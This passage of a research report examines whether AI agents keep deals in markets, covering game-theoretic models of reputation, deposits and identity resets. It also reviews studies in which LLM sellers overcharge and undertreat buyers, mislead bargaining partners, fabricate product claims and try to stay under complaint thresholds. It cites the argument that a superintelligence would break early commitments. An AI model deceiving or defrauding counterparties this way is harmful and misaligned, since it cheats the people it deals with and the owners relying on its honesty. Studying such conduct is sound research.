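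Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that AI systems will come to value promises in this way. They argue that people do because of how humans evolved. A good reputation brings benefits far in the future, and natural selection had difficulty finding genes that would make people keep promises only when their reputation was at stake. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and this crude instinct sometimes makes people keep promises at a loss.

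Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, should find the same shortcut. They expect that a model trained specifically to keep deals would acquire some related preference, which would lead to strange results in a far more capable system. They compare this to ice cream, which people like because of tastes that once helped their ancestors reproduce. They add that human honour is itself unreliable, as when European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

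Yudkowsky and Soares also argue on practical grounds that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would have nothing to fear from the humans it had made a deal with. Even if a young AI sincerely committed to a deal, people could not tell whether it would keep that commitment as it became more capable. They compare this to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four.

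One reply to the first half is that developers have options that evolution did not. They can reward promise-keeping directly, test for it and train again, using text in which people explain why promises matter. The evolutionary story can even support this reply, because if a simple aversion to cheating was easier to evolve than an accurate calculation of when cheating is profitable, it may also be easier to train. This is less reassuring for very capable agents, which could do the calculation. The reply also leaves open whether training makes agents value honesty for its own sake or only produces behaviour that passes the tests.

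*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, shares some of the pessimism but attributes it to how AI is trained. It argues that an AI trained to solve tasks alone, in a world it treats as fixed, is unlikely to cooperate, and it calls for AI that takes part in cooperation. On this view, whether an AI cooperates depends partly on choices developers can still change.

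The argument about power matters much less for ordinary trade, because two agents of similar ability can refuse each other's business and neither can seize the other's assets. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has made them talk like honourable people. They also think that two superintelligences could make binding deals by reading each other's minds, as FairBot does in a simple form.

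Their doubts about values still matter, because sellers of similar power also meet situations where nobody can punish them, such as a last trade before closing or carelessness that leaves no evidence. But the standard is lower than the one they apply to superintelligence. A buyer in the data-cleaning trade only needs the seller's dislike of cheating to be worth 6 for the few minutes the job takes, not to survive a vast increase in the seller's abilities. The comparison with the four-year-old does apply to long contracts, because before the work is due, an owner may replace the model that made the promise.

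### Whether cheats would displace honest agents

Suppose honest agents exist and owners copy whichever kind of seller has earned more. If buyers cannot tell sellers apart and pay them all, an honest seller earns 4 per trade and a cheat earns 10. Cheats therefore spread until fewer than two thirds of sellers are honest, and buyers then stop paying anyone.

Frank answered that honest people can survive if others can recognise them at some cost. Suppose a buyer can pay 1 to learn for certain whether a seller is honest, and let *h* be the share of honest sellers. Inspecting first and paying only honest sellers earns the buyer 5*h* − 1 on average, while paying without inspection earns 15*h* − 10. Inspecting is better than paying without inspection when *h* is below 0.9, and better than not trading when *h* is above 0.2.

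When between 20 and 90 per cent of sellers are honest, buyers inspect, cheats earn nothing and honest sellers spread. Above 90 per cent, buyers stop inspecting and cheats spread again. The market therefore settles at about 90 per cent honest sellers, with 60 per cent of buyers inspecting, which is just enough to hold a cheat's average earnings to 4. But if fewer than 20 per cent of sellers are honest at the start, inspection isn't worth its cost and trade never starts. Frank thought that people reveal their character through emotional signs that are hard to fake. Software has no such signs, so buyers would have to rely on the kinds of inspection that the third position requires.

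Yudkowsky and Soares note that agents which cooperate unconditionally usually vanish from evolutionary tournaments almost at once if any of the others are willing to cheat first. An honest agent does not have to cooperate unconditionally. It keeps the agreements it makes, but it can refuse to make one with a stranger or a known cheat, and it can insist on escrow. It gives up the profit from cheating, and the agents most at risk are those that are careless about whom they trust.

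Tests with language models give only indirect evidence. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 agents and gradually added others that always cheated, until these made up 47 per cent of the market. With no safeguard except communication, the original agents' average earnings fell from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50. When they could hand trades over to a mediator, their earnings rose from 359 to 407. So the original agents could still trade profitably when almost half the agents in the market always cheated.

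This experiment does not test displacement, because the losers stayed in the market and nobody copied the winners. Ng and Shen also told the agents they call honest to care only about their own utility, and they ran each condition only once.

Good conduct may also spread by persuasion. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams, one agent trained to cooperate could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone. An owner who builds an agent to cheat would presumably make it harder to persuade. In the fishing simulation, Huang and colleagues found that a single defector could cause the lake's fish stock to collapse.

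### Who would choose an honest agent

The fourth position also depends on people choosing to build and use honest agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that instructing models to be prosocial or training them on moral choices can help "when model providers and users choose to deploy it". Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict social dilemma, such as the file swap, every agent earns more when all are prosocial than when all are selfish, but they assume that all agents share the same λ. An owner choosing alone does better with a selfish agent unless the agent's partners can tell that it is selfish, so the choice of agent can itself fall into the gap.

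Supporters can reply that not everyone has to choose honesty. In a single trade, a buyer needs two thirds of sellers to be honest, but in a series of ten trades, a 1.7 per cent chance of meeting a principled seller was enough to get trade started. A company that supplies a model to thousands of owners also has more to lose than any one of them, because buyers who catch a few of its agents cheating may distrust the rest. It could make honesty the default even though each owner would profit from an exception. The company would have a commercial reason to build agents that value honesty for its own sake, much like Frank's owner looking for an honest manager.

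Certification could strengthen that reason. Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless counterparties can verify each other's values. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes that researchers identify and measure the agent properties that lead to good outcomes, so that the results could guide design and regulation. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, including Huang, also hold that aligned individuals "are not enough" and that institutions have to shape how agents behave together. An owner who wants an agent that cheats can still retrain a model whose weights are public, and doing so is most profitable when buyers have become used to honest sellers and stopped checking.

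## Are AI agents expected-utility maximisers?

Reputation and deposits make cheating unprofitable, which helps only if agents notice what is profitable and act on it. AI agents, like people, do this imperfectly. Whether their mistakes make cooperation easier or harder depends on the kind of mistake.

### Agents that settle for slightly less

Backward induction implies that no buyer will pay a seller that is known to close after ten trades, because the reasoning assumes that the seller takes every available gain. Roy Radner relaxed this assumption in a 1980 study of cartels with a known end date. He used epsilon-equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone.

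Suppose the buyer in the data-cleaning trade follows grim trigger for ten trades, ignoring interest in the calculation. A seller that always delivers earns 40. Its best alternative is to deliver nine times and then keep the last payment without delivering, which earns 46, or 0.6 more per trade. If the seller is content to be within 0.6 per trade of its best result, it will deliver every time, and a buyer that knows this will pay every time. In a series of a hundred trades, a tolerance of 0.06 per trade is enough.

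This assumption is generous, because a seller at the last trade has no reason to average the gain over trades it has already finished. If it instead counted only the remaining trades, including the present one, a seller with a tolerance of 0.6 would pass up a gain of 6 only when at least ten remained. Buyers would then refuse to pay for the last nine, so a series of a hundred would still produce 91 trades, but a series of ten would produce only one.

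Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limited memory can have a similar effect. He modelled each player as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for "nobody has cheated" and one for "somebody has". A machine that cheats only in the last of a hundred rounds needs a hundred states to count the rounds. If both machines in the file swap have fewer states than there are rounds, two grim triggers form an equilibrium even though everyone knows when the game ends.

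Software can count to a hundred with seven bits of memory, so this limit in its simplest form will rarely matter for an AI agent. Neyman's result also covers memories much larger than the number of rounds, but the strategies are then far more complicated. Radner's tolerance seems more realistic. It would fit the Kimi K2 agents that settled on variants of tit for tat even though they knew when each match would end.

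Other mistakes make cooperation harder. A seller that loses its deposit and does not connect the loss with its own cheating will cheat again. Let *a* be the chance that it makes the connection, and suppose that it gives a penalty only that much weight. The smallest deposit that works then rises from 6/*q* to

$$D \ge \frac{6}{aq}$$

If the detection probability is 0.5 and the seller makes the connection a quarter of the time, the required deposit rises from 12 to 48. If the seller never makes the connection, no deposit deters it.

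### Whether advanced AI must fit the theory

According to a well-known argument, such mistakes must disappear as AI systems improve. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it holds A, it will pay a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. It then holds A again and is three cents poorer. Similar arguments apply to other violations of expected utility theory. Since an advanced AI would not let others exploit it in this way, the argument goes, it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

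The philosopher Adam Bales examined this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails. It could fail in two ways. An agent with circular preferences can remember what it has already given up and refuse the third swap. It also loses nothing if nobody discovers its weakness. So an AI could do well in the situations it actually meets even if its preferences don't fit the theory everywhere.

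Market designers need agents to satisfy much less than the full theory. If an enforcer detects all cheating, a deposit above 6 will deter any agent that prefers more money to less. If detection is uncertain, the agent must also weigh a probability. An agent that treats a 10 per cent chance of loss as no chance at all won't be deterred by any deposit. If it exaggerates that chance, some deposit below 60 will deter it. How an agent treats small risks therefore matters more to market designers than whether all its preferences are consistent.

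### How coherent language models' preferences are

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

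They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in utility into a probability. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

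Larger models gave more coherent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle like the one above, compared with a quarter for random answers. More capable models also gave a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, a value closer to the average value of its outcomes, which is the central property of expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

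These results show that the models can rank outcomes consistently, but not that a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven newer models. The rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them. It then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

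Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Even the chance to save 1,000 lives did not improve the work. But when the researchers stressed how important it was to perform well, the judges preferred the resulting work about 77 per cent of the time. So the models were able to do better work, and an instruction to perform well improved it more than an outcome they had ranked highly.

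That study covered the quality of writing, and an agent's choice of whether to deliver may be different. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. If the same is true in markets, a reward could more reliably affect whether an agent delivers than how carefully it works.

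*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) compares what models choose in questionnaires with how they play games. Three models took 15 tests of attitudes to money, fairness and the environment, ten established and five newly designed, then played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. The preferences revealed by the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to a model's play in one game helped somewhat to predict its play in the others.

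The description that worked best combined a utility function with several kinds of mistake. Let *p*<sub>full</sub> be the chance that an agent chooses an action when it considers all remaining rounds, and *p*<sub>one</sub> the chance when it considers only the present one. The agent looks no further than the present round with probability ω, and with probability ℓ it picks at random among its *n* options. The chance of an action is then

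$$P = (1-\ell)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}} + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}\right] + \frac{\ell}{n}$$

The full version also includes a discount factor, a tendency to repeat the last action, and some randomness even when the agent compares its options.

In repeated trade, the share of short-sighted decisions would matter a lot. Suppose a seller thinks ahead in 80 per cent of trades and delivers in those, but cheats in the rest. A buyer that knows this should still pay, because the chance of delivery is above two thirds. Under grim trigger, however, their relationship would last only five trades on average. The buyer would want a more forgiving rule, but the seller would then also lose less by cheating deliberately.

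An agent can also make errors in representing its owner's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded that the dollar values language models derive from a person's description of what they want do not fit one stable utility function. A buyer agent could therefore follow the incentives correctly and still pay a price that is wrong for its owner.

### Fraud against buyers who look at the price

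Repeated trade needs both buyers and sellers to respond to incentives. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested both sides with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a market for credence goods. These are services such as car repair or medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers. A buyer had either a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. The major treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while the minor treatment cost 2 and solved only a small problem. Sellers announced a price for each treatment. A buyer could stay out of the market and receive 1.6. With no rules in place, a seller could provide the minor treatment for a large problem, provide the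 major treatment for a small problem, or charge the major price for the minor treatment.

When buyers and sellers met only once, GPT-5.1 sellers always planned to provide the minor treatment and charge the major price, whether the researchers told them to maximise their own payoff or gave them no goal. The buyers stayed out of the market. A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem brought every buyer in, although the sellers still overcharged.

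The researchers then let the same eight agents play for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and nearly all the buyers facing selfish sellers entered from the fourth round on, but the fraud continued. The table gives the percentage of large problems that sellers gave only the minor treatment when no rules restricted them. The figures for people come from an experiment with the same design that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published in 2011.

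| Sellers | Buyers could not identify sellers | Buyers could identify sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1, be fair to the buyer | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint payoff | 6 | 3 |

The selfish sellers behaved as the theory predicts. Everyone knew that the market would end after 16 rounds, and each buyer could learn only from its own dealings. Under these conditions, backward induction predicts that selfish sellers will not become honest just because buyers can identify them.

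The buyers' behaviour is harder to explain. When they could identify the selfish sellers, the four buyers earned $55 in total over the 16 rounds, but they would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. Each could see its own past results, yet they kept buying as long as prices were low. The first position depends on the threat that buyers will stop paying a seller that cheats, and that threat was therefore missing. Identifying sellers did help when the sellers had no stated goal, raising the buyers' total from $103 to $184.

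The buyers also failed to work out the sellers' incentives from their prices. In one version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they provided, so a seller that earned the same margin on both treatments had no reason to choose the wrong one. In single encounters, the sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, for margins of 2 and 1. Buyers should therefore have expected the minor treatment every time. Buying would then have earned them 1 on average, less than the 1.6 from staying out, yet they all bought. The selfish sellers charged about 5 and 9, for equal margins of 3, and no one bought from them. Refusing was sensible, because these sellers mostly planned to cheat despite the equal margins, but the pattern suggests that the buyers reacted to how high the prices were rather than to the margins.

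Telling sellers to care about the buyer nearly eliminated undertreatment, as the fourth position would predict. But the sellers told to maximise the joint payoff lost money because they set their prices too low, so an owner who has to cover costs could not use them for long.

### Dishonesty that does not pay

A payoff-maximiser lies when lying brings it more money. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that some models misled their partners but got less than half of the gains. Two copies of a model bargained over a cheap product, such as a kilogram of rice, for up to six rounds. In each round both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint.

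In some trials, only one side knew both the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Another model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations and scored the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at its own expense). A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. It also scored the uninformed side's credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 4 meant complete trust. The table gives the results when the seller was the informed side. The last column is the seller's share of the difference between the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum.

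| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Seller's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 42 |

Game theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gains, but in every model it got less than half. The same happened when the buyer was informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side made concessions towards it.

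These scores don't measure cheating as this report uses the word, because no agreement existed yet. Many people also accept bluffing about one's limit as part of bargaining, and the scores rest on the judgement of one model. Still, the agents misled their partners without gaining the advantage in the deal, so profit-seeking alone describes their behaviour poorly.

Training can make an agent behave more like a payoff-maximiser. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, according to its share of the gains. When they trained only the buyer, prices fell by about 45 per cent of the difference between the two limits, and the buyer's honesty score dropped by 0.35. Training only the seller raised prices and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price exceeded what the untrained buyer thought the product was worth. The researchers did not reward deception,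 so an owner who trains an agent only on profit may unintentionally make it more dishonest.

Instructions to pursue profit have a less uniform effect. In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol paid its customers far more than Claude Opus 5 did. Sol may have cared about the customers, or it may have expected satisfied customers to come back, and the totals are consistent with either motive. Sol also undercut a minimum price it had proposed itself, so its generosity to customers did not reflect a general habit of keeping its word.

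### A penalty that sellers did not learn from

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a July 2026 study of online merchants by Mingdai Yang and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether a reputation penalty changes a language model's behaviour. The researchers showed each merchant agent only some of the true features of a product from a real brand catalogue, and the agent wrote a listing to compete with its rivals. Because the researchers knew all the features, they could measure the fabrication rate, the share of the claims a merchant added that had no basis in the product's record.

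Even when instructed to be honest, the four models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent under competition. Of six wordings of the instruction, only a warning that described the reputation penalty helped much, and it worked only on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not on Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 27B. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated 48 and 43 per cent of their added claims, respectively, when told to win at all costs. All four models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

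When language models acting as buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, every model picked the dishonest listing at least 80 per cent of the time.

A platform usually cannot check such claims, so Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only complaints. Each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which recovers gradually over time. If *D* is the share of its buyers who complain in a round, its reputation falls by

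$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau)$$

The platform chooses *c*, the overall strength of the penalty. The researchers set the threshold τ at about 0.075 to allow for complaints that honest sellers would receive by mistake. The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice a lie and complain. With λ at 3.6, the researchers assume that misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with the worst reputation as about one with the best.

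Suppose that 27.5 per cent of buyers complain, which is 0.2 above the threshold. A seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.92*c*, while one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.56*c*. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5 per cent loses nothing. In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but lost 9 per cent of them under a constant penalty that forgave no complaints.

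The researchers compared four conditions to test whether the penalty changed the merchants' conduct. The first had no penalty. The second also had no penalty but included a short, general note asking the merchant to reflect. The third combined the penalty with the same note. In the fourth, a merchant whose reputation had fallen received a note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. This note did not mention honesty.

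The general note had almost no effect, with or without the penalty. Only the specific note together with the penalty reduced fabrication. When the merchants could keep the note in memory, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 in the others. Without memory, the merchants stopped fabricating while their reputation was falling and started again once it had recovered.

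These merchants did not connect lost sales with their own lies unless something prompted them to look for a cause. In the deposit formula, their *a* was close to zero. Even when the prompt explained in every round how fabrication would reduce reputation and sales, their fabrication rate stayed near 50 per cent, although they often mentioned the link in their reasoning.

The penalty can still protect buyers from a merchant that never learns, because a merchant with a poor reputation sells less. This protection works even if sellers don't respond to incentives, as long as buyers or a platform steer trade away from those with bad records.

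The merchants were also poor at exploiting the rule. A perfectly rational liar would mislead about 2 per cent of buyers, keeping complaints against it just below the threshold. When the researchers told language models to do this, the models lied far too often and lost their reputations. More capable agents might manage it, so better reasoning could make penalties more effective against careless lying but also help agents lie carefully enough to avoid them.

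### Telling calculated honesty from trained honesty

Yang and colleagues call the merchants' restraint self-interested, because the merchants lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying lost them sales. However, the merchants who faced no penalty never received the specific note. The researchers mention that when a version of the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even without a penalty. The note's wording may therefore explain some of the restraint that they attribute to the penalty.

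A better test would vary the penalty and the note separately. Three kinds of agent would then behave differently:

| Penalty | Note | Calculates what pays | Values honesty | Follows cues in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Honest | Honest | Lies |
| No | No | Lies | Honest | Lies |
| No | Yes | Lies | Honest | Honest |
| Yes | Yes | Honest | Honest | Honest |

The merchants' behaviour fits the last column best, since they still lied under the penalty without the specific note, and the repeated note made them honest even when there was no penalty. This isn't conclusive, because a calculating merchant might read a note about its reputation as a warning that lying was about to become costly. In a fair test, experimenters would tell agents truthfully in every condition whether lying had consequences, and confirm that the agents had understood.

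The same agent can also have several motives. Grok 4.1 Fast kept its agreement more often when Huang and colleagues told it that the agreement would be enforced, so part of its honesty depended on enforcement. Researchers could test whether the rest came from training or from an instruction to honour commitments by removing that instruction.

An experiment could measure how much an agent values honesty by offering a seller the same job many times with different deposits, at a detection probability of 0.5. A seller that cares only about money starts delivering when the deposit reaches 12, because its expected loss from cheating then equals the temptation of 6. A seller that starts at 8 has an expected loss of only 4, so it must be giving up a net gain of 2 to avoid breaking its word. A seller that delivers with no deposit values its word at 6 or more, and measuring how much more would require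 a more tempting job.

This measurement, like the simulated trades a buyer might run before placing an order, works only if the seller cannot tell it from real trade.

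## Does a cheating agent lose its future trade?

Repeated trade keeps a seller honest only if the seller itself loses business by cheating. Buyers can refuse to deal with a name that has a bad record, but the seller may be able to drop that name and return under a new one, which is called an identity reset. If resets are easy, even a very patient seller loses little from a bad record.

### What a reset costs in the example

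Suppose that in the data-cleaning trade a new identity costs *k* and buyers trust it at once. A seller that cheats gains the usual 6, pays *k* in the next period and then earns 4 per trade as before. Honesty therefore requires

$$\delta k \ge 6$$

Since δ is below 1, an identity that costs 6 or less deters nobody, however patient. (If a new identity costs more than all later trade is worth, the seller won't buy one, and the old threshold of δ = 0.6 applies.)

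As in Shapiro's model, buyers can make resets more expensive by paying newcomers less. Suppose a new seller must do its first jobs at a price of 6, which only covers its costs. A seller that cheats and starts again then earns 4 less on each of these jobs. The table compares this loss, valued at the time it cheats, with the temptation of 6.

| After cheating, the seller | Loss at δ = 0.9 | Loss at δ = 0.99 |
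|---|---|---|
| can never return | 36 | 396 |
| returns for a fee of 0.5, trusted at once | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| returns, one job without profit | 3.6 | 3.96 |
| returns, two jobs without profit | 6.84 | 7.88 |

The more patient seller loses eleven times as much from cheating as the less patient one if a cheat can never return, but about the same amount if it can. Making every newcomer do two jobs without profit is enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9, but it also reduces the value of entering the market for honest newcomers from 40 to 32.4.

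For these jobs, the newcomer has to be paid on delivery or accept escrow. If it were paid in advance, it could keep the first payment of 6 and start again, losing only 3.24 from the one-period delay in its profits.

### Why free names make distrust necessary

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (working paper 1999, journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick prove that when names are free, a large market can hardly do better than to penalize all newcomers for the wrongs of a few, even though this looks wasteful because most newcomers have done nothing wrong.

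Their players meet in random pairs and play the file swap, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. At α = 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average. The discount factor is 1 − α. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but any player can take a new identifier for free, and nobody can then tell that player from a real newcomer. Players also sometimes cheat by mistake.

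If players cannot change their names, a mild rule sustains cooperation. Everyone keeps the agreement with newcomers and with players in good standing, and cheats anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. Players then cheat only by mistake or to punish a mistake.

This rule fails when agents can change names freely, because a cheater can return under a new name and everyone will treat it well as a newcomer. The players could instead punish the whole market by all cheating forever once anyone has cheated. A cheater couldn't escape this punishment by changing names, but a single mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. Shorter collective punishments also fail, because in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

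The rule that survives is one Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Players in good standing keep their agreements, except that when a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer keeps the agreement and the veteran sometimes cheats. How often the veteran must do so follows from the temptation, which is 1. At α = 0.1, in a large market where mistakes are rare, a cheat has a 90 per cent chance of still being there in the next round. As a newcomer it would then lose 2 if it met a veteran that cheated it, which is the likely case, or 1 if it met another newcomer that it could have exploited as a veteran. Veterans must therefore cheat newcomers with a probability *d* of at least

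$$d = \frac{1}{0.9 \times (0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1)} \approx 0.58$$

The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. At α = 0.25 it falls to 0.86, so free names reduce the average payoff more in a market whose agents come and go quickly.

The proof that no equilibrium does much better has two main steps. First, veterans must on average be better off than newcomers by enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. Second, veterans cheating newcomers creates this difference with the smallest loss to the market as a whole, because each such act takes 2 from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, a net loss of only 1. In a large market with regular mistakes, the prospect of sparing newcomers in rounds that follow good behaviour gives a player no reason to hold back, because one more act of cheating barely changes the total.

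The theorem is about a game in which dues destroy value. When sellers can charge different prices, a newcomer that works for 6 loses 4 and its buyer gains 4, so value is lost only if newcomers stay away. Friedman and Resnick make a similar point about their first remedy, entry fees. A fee is a transfer, and the market could even share the proceeds among its members. But the fee must be high enough to deter whoever has the most to gain by cheating. If some sellers in our market take orders on which cheating saves 60, the fee at δ = 0.9 must be about 67, and an honest seller that can expect to earn a total of 40 from small jobs will not pay it.

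The other remedy is an identifier that each person can get only once in a given market. An intermediary checks who is asking and signs the new identifier without seeing it, as one could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary therefore knows that the person has an identifier, but not which one. Ordinary free names remain available, but nobody trusts them, so honest players choose permanent identifiers and full cooperation returns, apart from mistakes.

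For software agents, the permanent identifier would have to belong to the owner, because if each agent could have its own, an owner could create a new agent whenever it needed a clean record. Owners could still borrow other people's identities or set up new companies, so the identifier would make resetting a reputation expensive but not impossible.

### When a better reputation is more tempting

So far every order has been the same size. In practice, a good record brings an agent more business, which gives it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues modeled this tension.

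An agent's record in the model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The score *F* measures how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity *M* measures how much evidence supports that rating. Together they determine *v*, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In the main numerical example, *v* = √(*FM*), so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth as much business as an agent with a perfect score and a maturity of 1.

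In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee *f* on each unit of volume *v* and chooses how much to spend on quality; spending more raises its later reputation. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a fixed cost to start again, and has a newcomer's reputation in the next period. Both *fv* and θ*v* grow with reputation, so an agent with a better reputation can take more by cheating but also gives up more in future fees.

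Which of the two grows faster is easiest to see when records change so slowly that they are almost fixed. Honesty is then worth *fv*/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth θ*v* plus an amount that doesn't depend on the old reputation. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more attractive if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\delta}$$

In the data-cleaning trade, the seller earns 4 on a payment of 10 but could take all 10. The condition therefore holds when δ is below 0.6, the same threshold as under grim trigger. Gatta and colleagues' baseline has a fee of 0.06 and a θ of 0.7, so the threshold is about 0.91. An agent that handles large sums for a small commission needs to be much more patient than one that sells its own work.

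With their restart cost of 0.05 and a newcomer's score and maturity of 0.01 each, the formula implies that at δ = 0.9 cheating pays once volume passes about 0.45 of its maximum. An agent with a perfect score would work honestly until its maturity reached about 0.2, then cheat. Buyers who look for the best record would send their orders to the agents most likely to cheat. At δ = 0.95 the same agent would never cheat.

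A deposit proportional to volume helps because it grows with the amount the agent could steal. If holding the deposit costs 3 per cent per period and δ = 0.9, a deposit of about 8 per cent of volume makes cheating unprofitable in every case. However, the deposit also makes honest business less profitable, and in the model honest agents respond by spending less on quality. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a market should require no larger a deposit than it needs to deter cheating.

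They then solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 scores by 300 levels of maturity. Larger deposits and more patience generally reduced the share of records at which cheating was the best choice. When records changed faster, some of them no longer followed the rule that temptation only rises or only falls as reputation improves.

In Gatta and colleagues' model, agents generally had less reason to cheat if cheating forced them to restart under a new name than if they could keep the old one, which seems to contradict Friedman and Resnick. Cheating does little damage to the old name in this model. If each new rating has a weight of 0.1, one theft reduces a perfect score to 0.9, and business falls by about 5 per cent. When buyers look only at averages, a cheat with a long record may not need a new identity. Gatta and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration, so these results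 indicate the possible direction of the incentives but not how many real agents face them.

### Evidence from eBay and darknet markets

In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer with a good record sell matched batches of vintage postcards on the auction site, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more when he sold under his usual name.

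On a payment of 10, a difference of this size is 0.81 per trade. At δ = 0.9, it would outweigh the seller's temptation of 6 only if buyers kept discounting the new name for at least 17 trades. eBay buyers had other protections, so buyers in a market without any might discount newcomers more. Still, the lower price newcomers get may be too small to deter resets by itself.

In a second part of the experiment, one or two negative ratings did not reduce what buyers would pay a new seller. This surprised the researchers, but it is roughly what should happen when sellers can easily take new names. Anyone with a bad record can then return as a newcomer, so buyers have little reason to treat newcomers and sellers with bad records differently.

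Established sellers do have trade to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) used the histories of eBay sellers to show that weekly sales growth fell from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent after a seller's first negative rating. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have cheated because they were about to leave, as the theory predicts. Others may have left because they were doing badly, or neglected their last orders without meaning to defraud anyone. An account's history also cannot show whether its owner came back under another name.

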